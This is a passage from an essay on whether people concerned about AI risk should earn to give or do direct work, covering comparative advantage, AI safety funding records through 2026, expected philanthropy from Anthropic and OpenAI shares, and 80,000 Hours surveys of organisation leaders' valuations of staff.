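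These tests are more useful for direct work than for earning, because a job offer states the salary. Ben can estimate to within a few thousand dollars what he could donate next year, but the $300,000 value of his direct work is a guess. If the true figure were $450,000, he and Asha would have the same ratio and it would not matter which of them earned first. His pay in later years is less certain. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts whose rankings tended to drop after they moved to another firm, which suggests that some of their success came from their old team.

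### Comparing yourself with the rest of the field

Personal fit is how you compare with everyone who might take a job, while comparative advantage is how you compare with people who share your goal and could do other things for it. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, also from 2018, shows how the two can conflict. Suppose you are a good software engineer and would be average at running a nonprofit's operations, so personal fit favours engineering and donating. But the other candidate for the operations job could work in finance and donate more than you could. The two of you would then do more good if you took the operations job, because that would leave her free to earn.

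When 80,000 Hours was founded, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt could each have run it or earned to give to support it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and that Matt could earn more, so Todd ran the organisation. According to 80,000 Hours, earning to give might have been the better choice for Todd if Matt's abilities were left out of the comparison.

According to the same article, people often make the mistake of concluding that they should earn to give simply because they could earn a lot. Some people already in direct work could donate more than $500,000 a year, so someone who could donate $150,000 may be relatively better suited to direct work.

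80,000 Hours' general method, the portfolio approach, is to list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out who should ideally take each one, and then choose whatever moves the community closest to that arrangement. Nobody can do this exactly, because it would require knowing everyone's options and many people would not change jobs anyway. So 80,000 Hours advises starting with the job where you would do the most good if everyone else's plans were fixed, and adjusting if you learn something about how you compare with others.

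Some critics think that ideas like this need a different kind of ethics, in which groups make choices and bear responsibility. The philosopher Hilary Greaves disagrees in a discussion also called *Doing good together*. She argues that some of the best ways of doing good need deliberate coordination, but that one can explain this entirely in terms of individuals. The example of Asha and Ben supports her view, because each needs to know only what the other will do.

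### When coordination fails

The best choice of role depends on whether other people will adjust to yours. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Carlie and Dave choose between research and outreach, each of which has room for only one person. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 or 4. Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie would add nothing by joining him, so she should do research and add 2.

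Who should earn to give also depends on shared values. If Ben sends half his donations to malaria charities, he gives only $75,000 to AI safety. To someone who cares only about AI risk, his threshold rises from $2 to $4, so Asha, whose threshold is $3, should now be the first to switch to earning when money becomes scarce. People in the AI safety community have different priorities, so an agreement about who should earn also has to cover where the money will go.

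Other people's abilities are even harder to know. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* (2022), a post by a recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes applicants who rule themselves out. For instance, they say they are the best in the world at running their company's obscure database, so they should stay there and leave the nonprofit job to somebody better suited to it. But a nonprofit may need a middling graphic designer more than the company needs a brilliant database engineer. The post concludes that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them, and that candidates should apply and let the employer compare them. This is good advice for anyone who does not know the other applicants, but the employer still has to ask what the candidates would do if it rejected them, and few employers can check the answers.

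The theory also assumes that Ben's money can buy someone else's work. Mark Xu doubts that money can easily be turned into talented staff. Two researchers who are half as good and need twice the managing do not make up for one excellent one. Funders who cannot judge research themselves also have to trust that the researcher shares their goals, and a higher salary does not ensure this. A commenter on Xu's essay offered Rethink Priorities as a counterexample, since it had hired researchers who would not otherwise have worked in the area and could have hired more with more money. Another commenter replied that it was hiring from a pool of people that others had built up. If that pool is nearly empty, the field is like Carlie and Dave's community after the $120 gift, and another donor adds little.

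### Following the scarcer input

In a field of a thousand people, Ben's choice hardly affects the value of a donated dollar. He needs to know only whether that value is above $2, and nothing about Asha. 80,000 Hours concedes that comparative advantage may matter less in large populations for this reason, and more in small teams. Ben could therefore ignore the ideal arrangement and supply whatever is scarcer now.

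Nobody publishes the value of a donated dollar, and broad statements about what is scarce have misled people. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how the effective altruism movement first told people it was short of money, and many of them turned to earning to give. It then said it was short of talent. Recent graduates with no work experience thought this meant them, but organisations wanted particular skills that few people had, and the graduates could not find jobs and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reported that leaders would give up large sums to keep certain staff, but added that readers should not necessarily aim for those posts, since they demanded rare combinations of skills.

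The shortage in AI safety can be just as specific. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, who are recruiting, says they expect to grant roughly $1 billion from their main donor in 2026 and need more grantmakers to do it well. That is a reason for an experienced researcher with good judgement to consider grantmaking. A new graduate can learn little from it, except that Coefficient is probably not short of another $20,000 a year in donations.

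Shortages also end, sometimes because many people respond to them at once. 80,000 Hours has guessed that about 15% of people should earn to give in the long term. *Should you switch away from earning to give*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these should be the people with the strongest comparative advantage in earning, such as quantitative traders and people well into a lucrative career. It advises them to wait a year or two and see what others do before they switch. A trader loses little by waiting, since she keeps donating, but the advice suits a graduate less well, because she has to choose a first job.

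### Trying for direct work and not getting it

The theory compares two jobs as if both were on offer. In practice, many people who want direct work apply repeatedly and are never hired. The blogger Celeste questions whether most of them should be trying, arguing that money is the strongest tool for changing the world that anyone but a genius or a saint has, though Celeste allows that AI safety is a partial exception. Nottingham replies, in *a rapid response to celeste re e2g*, that people can create a job, for example by starting an organisation with venture capital, or put an ordinary job to better use, as an academic can by choosing useful research. In the comments, Celeste called this a very good argument. Someone who takes either route displaces nobody and uses none of the field's donations, but needs more initiative, and often more experience, than someone applying for an existing job.

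Nottingham also doubts that the high salary will last. If AI replaces a software engineer within two to six years, she may donate less than $300,000 in total, at a time when newly rich AI company staff are giving away billions. But AI that can do her job could also do much of a junior researcher's, so the risk of replacement is a reason to act soon on either path. The new donors are a stronger argument against earning to give, because they lower the value of her donations but not of her direct work.

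*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job hunting*, by a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours full time, argues that most people's best option is a role outside the effective altruism movement's organisations. It can be worth spending a long time acquiring the skills for a valuable role. For AI safety, outside roles include posts in governments, universities and AI companies, where someone outside the movement pays the salary. Unlike nonprofit posts, these carry the risk that the employer will have other priorities and never let the employee work on safety.

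Ben can keep his salary while he finds out whether anyone would hire him. Suppose he would stay in a direct-work job for three years and a donated dollar is worth $1. The job would then do $450,000 more good than donating (3 × 150,000), provided the post would otherwise stay empty. If applying takes up five weeks of paid work, he donates about $15,000 less, so it is worth trying if his chance of success is more than one in 30. If he has to quit and search for a year, he donates $150,000 less and needs a chance of more than one in three. If the job would otherwise go to a good runner-up, he would need a better chance in both cases. If a donated dollar were worth $2, he would have no reason to apply.

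## Funding records: how much money AI safety has had, 2012 to 2026

Grant databases and budgets show how much money the field had, but not what a donated dollar is worth. The people who compiled them counted different things, so the amounts below do not form a single series.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from AI, company researchers included |
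| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | About $9 million | A forecast of the same |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruist donors, as 80,000 Hours estimated it |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants from the three main funders |
| 2024 | $111 million | Grants from all the main funders, a few public and company programmes included |
| 2025 | Over $400 million | Coefficient's grants alone |
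| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's plan alone |

The first three rows come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all AI safety work, so the totals for 2012 and 2013 were presumably even smaller. The count includes safety researchers at companies, at roughly $300,000 each, so some of this money did not come from donors.

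The 2017 figure is uncertain. 80,000 Hours writes that donors gave around $9 million that year, but the number appears to come from another version of the same count, published in February 2017, when the year had barely begun. AI Impacts gives $10.5 million in its version and calls its 2017 data "a very loose guess".

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from grant records in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The total again depends heavily on what is counted. One reader projected $189 million for 2024, including $20 million for a British government taskforce and $30 million for safety teams at AI companies. The post's total, based on grants actually made that year, was $111 million and included neither.

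Governments may now spend more on AI safety than donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates this change to around 2023 and also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. But national institutes and investors pay for work unlike that of the nonprofits Ben would support, so the philanthropic totals are more relevant to him.

### Large funders and the overhang

Large donors arrived in 2017. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Coefficient granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, which was about two years of MIRI's budget. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for a new grants programme, and the Long-Term Future Fund opened for donors who wanted experts to choose their grants. The OpenAI grant alone was more than three times the $9 million forecast, but the forecast was made before the grant and counted money only when groups spent it.

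By 2021 many people thought the field had more money than good projects, which Benjamin Todd called a funding overhang. He estimated that since 2015 the capital committed to effective altruist causes had grown by about 37% a year, actual spending by 21%, and the number of committed people by 14%. Over six years, those rates multiply capital by more than six, spending by about three and the number of people by about two. His estimates cover the whole movement, and AI safety was only part of it. Still, if capital grows that much faster than the number of people, one more donor adds little.

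Much of that capital was paper wealth in technology shares and cryptocurrency. In August 2022, after both had crashed, Todd said that the total had halved. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had earned to give on a very large scale, went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had existed for nine months. The LessWrong overview estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. At that pace it would have given over $60 million in a full year, more than the $46 million that Coefficient gave in 2023. The bankruptcy process also required many recipients to return money they had received after 11 August.

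In 2023, some people in the field argued that the overhang had gone and that lack of money now limited grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Funding had been roughly flat for two years, while the number of researchers had grown by about 30% a year and the number of organisations by about 15%. If those rates are right, funding per researcher had fallen by about 40%. Later grant records also show flat funding. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn's main vehicle) and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023 and about $81 million in 2024, as an increase from Coefficient offset a fall at Tallinn's fund.

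The advice of 2021 was out of date within two years. Someone who left a trading job in 2021 because AI safety had plenty of money might have found her new employer short of funds in 2023.

### Growth since 2025

Funding then rose very quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant applicants and donors, lists each funder's giving in 2025 and its expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
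|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are about $540 million and $1.8 billion. Some money is counted twice, since one funder may give through another, and some of the inputs are guesses. For example, Longview's $350 million is twice what it had moved by June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million covers all its causes, though *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of it to AI.

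The jump from 2024 is also partly due to a difference in what was counted. Coefficient's $400 million is the sum of its public grants from two funds, while the $64 million recorded for 2024 covers a narrower set of grants. But this difference could not explain most of a sixfold rise. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research alone (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), four times what the whole field was expected to spend in 2017.

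80,000 Hours guesses that AI safety had received less than $5 billion in philanthropic money in total by mid-2026. Donors may soon offer the field that much every year.

### Money from AI companies

The expected money comes from shares in two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the total at $370 billion in a blog post, *The third wave of American philanthropy*. About $220 billion of this is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, at a company valuation of $850 billion. Another $90 billion is the Anthropic founders' pledge, and $60 billion is employees' donations with the company's matching gifts. If the donors spend 10% a year, that makes $37 billion a year for all causes. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%, it approaches $100 billion a year.

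Ransohoff called this napkin math and noted that either company could stumble as FTX had. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10% as a reasonable guess but warns that the range of outcomes is wide because it depends on two volatile valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so market prices have replaced some of these guesses. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 four days after the debut, and the table below uses that price for the Anthropic figures.

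| Pool | Pledged or held | When the owners can sell | Given so far | Given to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $118 billion | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | No published total | No published total |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | No published total | No published total |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable | No grants announced | No grants announced |
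| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion, at the May valuation | Not easily in May 2026 | $130 million by about July 2026 | Perhaps $250 million during 2026 |

The total is now about $480 billion, $110 billion more than in May. Most of the increase is the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October. The founders owned about 10% of the company, less than the 13% Ransohoff assumed, but the company was worth far more than assumed.

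#### Pledged

The founders' pledge is the least certain of these amounts. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes it as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Its value also depends on the share price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the price from the last private funding round. Less than a month later, the same pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the sale price.

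About half of the company's employees take part in a programme in which it matches donated shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion in shares, which would bring $53 billion in matching gifts at $95 a share.

#### Sellable

Most of the owners cannot sell yet, because newly listed companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months. Even after they sell, charities may not receive the money soon. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take the tax deduction now and choose a charity later, with no deadline. Fortune (2026) reported in August that these accounts held over $300 billion in the United States and paid out only about a quarter of it each year. That rate is slow for a donor who thinks AI might be dangerous within five years, but much faster than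 the 10% in Ransohoff's estimate.

A new foundation can start by giving far less than 10% of its assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, planned to give $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its assets.

#### Given to AI safety

Nobody has promised a fixed share of any of this to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep its own safety research in-house, and suggests the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The only example it works through is helping workers harmed by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

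The founders also have broad interests. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to a children's savings programme.

The company's recent cash commitments give a similar impression. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and action on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the Public First Action money, 9% of the total, would count as AI safety on most definitions.

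### Testing a forecast

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, July 2026) estimates how much yearly funding for AI safety, strictly defined, could come from the $370 billion in assets. This requires guessing when the owners can sell, how fast they will pay out, and what share will go to AI safety. In the middle scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money well. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032, and from 2033 the field could use all the money available.

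Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and three of its assumptions look doubtful.

The model starts from total funding of $0.22 billion in 2025, about half of what Coefficient alone gave. A stricter definition of AI safety might explain some of the gap. But funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and even if only half of that met the stricter definition, the field would reach the model's 2028 capacity two years early. If capacity started at $0.54 billion and grew by the same factor of 4.2, it would reach about $2.3 billion in 2028, and less money would be left unspent.

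In the model, Anthropic's founders give AI safety $3.68 billion a year from a pool of $78 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion from $222 billion. If both paid out 10% of their assets a year, the founders would have to direct 47% of their giving to AI safety and the Foundation 14%. The founders' share is possible, since Coefficient plans to spend about half of its 2026 money on AI safety, but Coefficient has spent a decade building that programme. The Foundation would need to give nearly 13 times the $250 million it may give to AI safety this year.

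The model's estimate of yearly funding leaves out Anthropic's employees, who can start selling stock before the founders can. If they paid out 10% of their $70 billion and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, they would add $700 million a year. The model also predates the Public Benefit Fund and the rise in the founders' wealth. These omissions make its total too low, but the assumed proportions probably make it too high.

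The model is most useful for showing how much the answer depends on its assumptions. If 10% of the $480 billion were paid out each year and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $2.4 billion a year, more than all its funders expect to give in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation's current payout rate of about 0.5%, the same 5% share would be $120 million. Both figures also depend on share prices. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, lost $12 billion in value between the Thursday of the debut and the following Monday.

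### What the next dollar is worth

Each additional dollar usually does less good as funding grows, because funders pay for the best projects first. Suppose a funder has five proposals that cost $10 million each and would do 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1 units of good. With $20 million, it funds the first two, and another $10 million would do 5 units. With $40 million, it funds the first four, and another $10 million would do only 1 unit, a fifth as much.

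Now suppose that, while the budget doubles, three new teams apply with proposals worth 9, 7 and 6 units. The funder's $40 million pays for the projects worth 10, 9, 8 and 7, and the next $10 million would do 6 units of good, more than it would have done when the budget was half as large. A budget total is therefore little guide to the value of another donation unless one also knows how many good proposals there are. In 2023 the total had hardly changed, but more people were competing for it.

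If each doubling of research brings a fixed gain, as Hazem assumes, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If the field's money grew from $540 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, a dollar worth $4 to Ben's nonprofit would now be worth $1.20. That is below Ben's threshold of $2, so he should apply for direct work. If the number of good researchers had also grown by 30% that year and the value depended on money per researcher, the dollar would be worth about $1.60, which is still below his threshold. The advice would change only if good projects had increased much faster.

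This is an average, and the money is spread unevenly across the field. The Long-Term Future Fund gives small sums to individuals and new projects, with a median AI safety grant of about $25,000. It gave about $4 million to AI safety in each of 2023 and 2024, and the funder bulletin now lists it at about $3 million, with possible payment delays. Newer schemes that make similar grants are also small. A researcher who needs $25,000 to test an idea may have gained little from the extra billion.

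Some recipients also cannot or will not take some of the new money. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and Anthropic has ruled out spending the Public Benefit Fund's shares on lobbying or political giving. A donation to such work is less likely to displace other funding than $20,000 given to a group that Coefficient already funds, because Coefficient may then give that group $20,000 less. The donation's effect would then depend on how Coefficient uses the money it saves, which may sit unspent for a year or more if Coefficient lacks the grantmakers to spend it.

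The timing of the new money matters for anyone choosing a career now. A graduate who starts earning in 2027 will make most of her donations after Anthropic's employees and founders can sell their shares. Someone who already has savings can give before then, while her money is a larger share of AI safety funding.

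## Surveys of organisation leaders, 2017 to 2019

In three surveys between 2016 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked organisation leaders how much money they would have given up to keep a colleague, which funding records do not show. Some leaders said they would give up millions of dollars for three years of one person's work. Many people in effective altruism accepted these figures, but 80,000 Hours came to distrust them.

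In the first survey, in August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked organisations how much they would have to receive in donations to be indifferent between hiring and not hiring their most recent recruit. Twelve answered, with a median of $307,000 and a mean of $505,000. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) took the mean as a threshold and concluded that anyone able to donate more than $500,000 in the time they would have spent in such a job should earn to give instead. But the question did not specify whether the donation was a single payment or a yearly one. People in their late twenties stay in a job for about four years, so the median answer could mean anything from $77,000 to $307,000 a year.

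### The question and the answers

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and say how much compensation they would have needed to be indifferent about that person being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years. In 2018, it asked how much they would need to receive today to be indifferent about a current employee "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Leaders answered the 2018 question once for senior hires, such as a director of research or a chief executive, and once for junior hires, such as a research assistant or an events organiser.

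| Answer | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.2 million |
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |

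The means are far above the medians because a few leaders named very large sums. In 2018, nine of the 27 leaders valued a senior hire at $10 million or more, and their answers make up at least 45% of the total. In 2017, a single answer had an even larger effect. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) originally reported a senior mean of $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without the outlier, which implies that one leader named roughly $100 million. The median is therefore a better guide for someone considering a single job offer.

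80,000 Hours called the 2018 answers very similar to those of 2017, but the median for senior hires had tripled. The new wording may partly explain the increase, since losing a colleague can feel worse than never having had one. Some leaders had also read the previous year's results, which may have influenced their answers.

Only seven of the 37 people who took part in 2018 were at organisations that built AI or studied its risks, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Four more were at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, and the others came from more than a dozen organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. A researcher at the Sentience Institute, a think tank, had questioned the make-up of the 2017 sample, counting 14 respondents who worked on effective altruism in general, 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. Robert Wiblin, who ran the survey for 80,000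 Hours, replied that he had tried to include every organisation with full-time staff that effective altruists had founded or mostly led.

### Money and people, now or later

80,000 Hours also asked leaders how large a donation in three years would have to be to match $100,000 today. The median answer implied a discount rate of 16% a year, so about $156,000 in three years would be worth $100,000 now. The median rate in 2017 was 14%. The leaders disagreed widely, and six of the 26 who answered in 2018 gave rates above 50%.

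80,000 Hours asked leaders how long they would have waited to get two people as able as their last good hire, instead of that one person. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate on staff of 41% a year (1.41² ≈ 2). Three leaders would have waited only six months, which implies 300% a year.

Taken literally, these discount rates favour acting sooner on both paths. A donor whose savings earn 5% a year should give now, and a student who spends two more years on training would have to become twice as useful to make up for the delay. In 2017, 80,000 Hours suggested that financially secure donors could bring their giving forward, perhaps by extending a mortgage. In 2018 it strongly advised readers against making major changes based on the discount rates. For example, an organisation about to run out of money has a very high rate, but this should concern donors only if rescuing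 it is one of the best uses of their money. Some leaders also gave little weight to the second of the two later hires because they needed only one person with those skills.

The leaders named a sum they would want today, but someone who earns to give donates each year, so comparing the two also depends on the discount rate. At 16%, the 2018 junior median of $450,000 equals about $200,000 a year for three years, and the senior median of $3 million equals about $1.3 million a year. The 2017 junior median, at that year's rate, equals only about $108,000 a year. Kaufman gave $125,000, so he should have stayed at Google according to the 2017 answers but taken a junior post according to the 2018 answers.

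### AI safety researchers

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular job. Eighteen leaders answered. Three of the roles concerned AI:

| Someone who could get a job in | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.3 million | $8.2 million |
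| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1.4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| AI policy, as a senior security staffer in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.8 million | $21.5 million |

These sums are for a whole career, so 80,000 Hours expected them to be higher than the figures for three years. But the median for a technical researcher was below the $3 million that the median leader wanted for losing a senior colleague for three years. The discount rate on staff could explain much of this, because at 41% a year, the first three years make up almost two thirds of a career's value (1 − 1/1.41³ ≈ 0.64).

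At the leaders' 16% discount rate for donations, $2.5 million today is worth about as much as giving $400,000 a year for a 40-year career. Few software engineers could give that much. By the same calculation, the 10th percentile answer of $350,000 equals $56,000 a year, which many could afford. The leaders were also valuing someone who could already get the job, so a graduate who hopes to become a safety researcher would have to multiply the sum by her chance of succeeding.

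It is also unclear what the leaders thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would cut other catastrophic-risk grants that year, while others may have thought of the last dollars it would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. A leader who expected those last dollars to achieve little would name a high price for a researcher, but that price would be weak evidence of the value of a donation to an AI safety group now.

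### Short of people or short of money

80,000 Hours asked leaders to rate from 0 to 4 how far a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back. From 2017 to 2018, the average rating rose from 2.6 to 2.8 for talent and from 1.1 to 1.5 for funding. Some leaders gave low ratings to both, perhaps because their organisations lacked managers or ideas, or were already the right size.

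The 2017 survey also asked leaders how much more good they would do over three years if their funding doubled, and how much more if the quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. So they thought applicants mattered more, but by a much smaller margin than valuing an employee at $3 million might suggest.

These answers allow a rough check on the dollar figures. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, enough for about ten people. Doubling its funding for three years would cost $3 million, and a leader who agrees with the median answer would expect this to raise output by 28%. If she also wants $3 million to give up one senior colleague, she must think that person is responsible for more than a quarter of the group's output. This is believable for a founder, but less so for an ordinary director in a team of ten. A leader of the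 same group who named $10 million would value one colleague at more than three times the gain from doubling the budget.

At the same 2017 meeting, 20 people guessed how much more good a well-informed donor could do with a $1 billion lottery prize than with $100 million. The median guess was 4.5 times as much, so the average dollar of the larger prize would do a little less than half as much good as that of the smaller one. If the value of a donated dollar in AI safety fell at this rate, the growth from $540 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026 would reduce it from $4 to about $2.60, rather than to the $1.20 that a fixed gain per doubling implies. Ben should earn to give while a donated dollar is worth more than $2, so he would then have reason to keep earning. The 20 people were guessing about effective altruism as a whole, so this shows only how much Ben's choice depends on how quickly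 returns diminish.

### The argument in October 2018

80,000 Hours announced the 2018 results on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018). Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, replied the next day that he had no trouble finding junior staff and had turned away strong senior applicants. He said he lacked money and would soon lack managers, but felt no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to effective charities, later wrote that money was overwhelmingly his organisation's main constraint too.

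Other readers asked why, if one recent hire was worth millions, these organisations were hiring slowly and rejecting people who seemed qualified. Wiblin answered in 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) that the leaders had been valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. An organisation of fewer than 30 people can absorb only a few newcomers a year, so it gains a lot from a better person in each place but still rejects many good applicants. It also has reason to be cautious, because one bad hire can undo the work of several good ones.

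A commenter pointed out that this was an argument for earning to give. An organisation that has offered someone a job has finished selecting her but still has to train her and learn to trust her, which it doesn't have to do with a donor. Wiblin replied that donations also create this work if the organisation spends them on new staff. The commenter doubted that it would, since organisations deliberately growing slowly would be more likely to raise salaries, advertise or pass the money on to others.

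Benjamin Todd guessed that hiring someone takes a month of senior staff time, worth five months of a junior employee's. A junior hire who stays for 36 months is then worth about 14% less (5 ÷ 36), which would reduce the 2018 median from $450,000 to about $390,000. He thought leaders had already allowed for the time spent managing the person afterwards. The commenter was sceptical, because leaders he had spoken to lowered their figures when he pressed them about staff time. 80,000 Hours later conceded that a leader could easily forget to subtract management time. If many did, the correction should be much larger than 14%.

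The commenter also thought that rejected candidates were finding less useful work than before, which reduces what the successful applicant adds. He now thought a runner-up would more likely than not be unemployed for a long time, or keep an ordinary job and donate much less than the figures in the survey. This is a strong reason, especially for junior posts, to think that the leaders' figures overstate what one more applicant contributes.

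Wiblin eventually agreed that the wording had probably been a mistake. He had asked about past hires because he thought leaders could judge the value of past hires more reliably than that of future ones, but readers had not realised how different the two were.

### Four explanations

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours gave four explanations for the high figures. All four could be true at once, but each has different implications for someone choosing between the two paths.

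The leaders' estimates may have been wrong. Most had spent only a couple of minutes on the question. A manager can easily picture losing a colleague, but not all the ways the team would adapt or the useful things it might do with the money. Leaders may also want to believe that their staff, and therefore they themselves, are exceptional. In 2017 several answered another question with one divided by the number they meant. Leaders could also have guessed too low, either by overlooking that a junior hire may later become a manager or by avoiding a high figure for fear of discouraging donors. 80,000 Hours still thought that mistakes had probably inflated the estimates. Someone who agrees has reason to ignore the dollar figures and consider how good the organisation is and how well the job suits her.

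High figures are not absurd, however. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities. If a recruit improved the impact of those recommendations by 2%, that would be worth $6 million over three years, or $2.7 million after subtracting $100,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in management time. These numbers are illustrative. GiveWell can count the money it moves, but AI safety groups have no comparable measure of output, so their leaders' figures are harder to check.

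The best of many applicants may also be much better than the next, and subtracting the cost of management widens the gap. Jobs at these organisations often required an unusual combination of skills and a detailed knowledge of effective altruism, which few people had. If this is the main explanation, a high figure is a good reason for an outstanding candidate to take the job, but not for anyone else to do so.

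Alternatively, the organisations may have found it easy to raise money, so that another donation was worth little to them. In principle a leader could pass the money on to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had considered this. If easy fundraising explains the figures, they are a reason to donate elsewhere rather than to stop earning to give.

Answers from poverty and animal welfare groups only loosely fit this explanation. Six people at such groups answered the same question in 2018, and their median values were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, about a twelfth of those in the main survey. Global health charities can usually find a good use for more money, so it makes sense that they would put a lower dollar value on a hire. Yet staff at these groups rated their shortages of talent and funding much as the main sample did, at 2.6 and 1.6 respectively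 when converted to the same 0-to-4 scale. A group's rating of its own talent shortage is therefore a poor guide to the dollar value it puts on a hire.

The last explanation is that staff are hard to replace. Search, selection and training can take more than a year, and the organisation must start again if the new person does not work out. Even after a long application process, Open Philanthropy usually could not tell whether a research analyst would be a good fit until about two months into a trial. This gives people already doing useful work a reason to stay, but it does not give outsiders a reason to apply, because hiring them would involve the same delays and risks.

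### Why they did not raise pay

A leader who would give up $450,000 to keep an assistant could presumably offer the next one a better salary. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders why they did not raise salaries. One guessed that raising them by half would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would need a rise too. Another said that no reasonable amount of money would attract more qualified people, because "They just don’t really exist." Others worried about resentment among existing staff or thought that the most suitable candidates cared least about pay.

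80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* calculates that if an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh, the new hire costs about twice the old salary. If that salary was $60,000, the ten rises cost $60,000 a year and the new hire's pay is $66,000. The total of $126,000 is still less than the $200,000 a year implied by the median answer for a junior hire. So either the higher pay would not have attracted anyone suitable, or the leaders did not value a new hire that highly.

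Behar preferred ordinary labour economics, arguing in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* that organisations offering uncompetitive pay should expect to find hiring hard. Donors may be able to fix a shortage that occurs at low salaries, which gives some people a reason to earn to give.

### The advice to ignore the numbers

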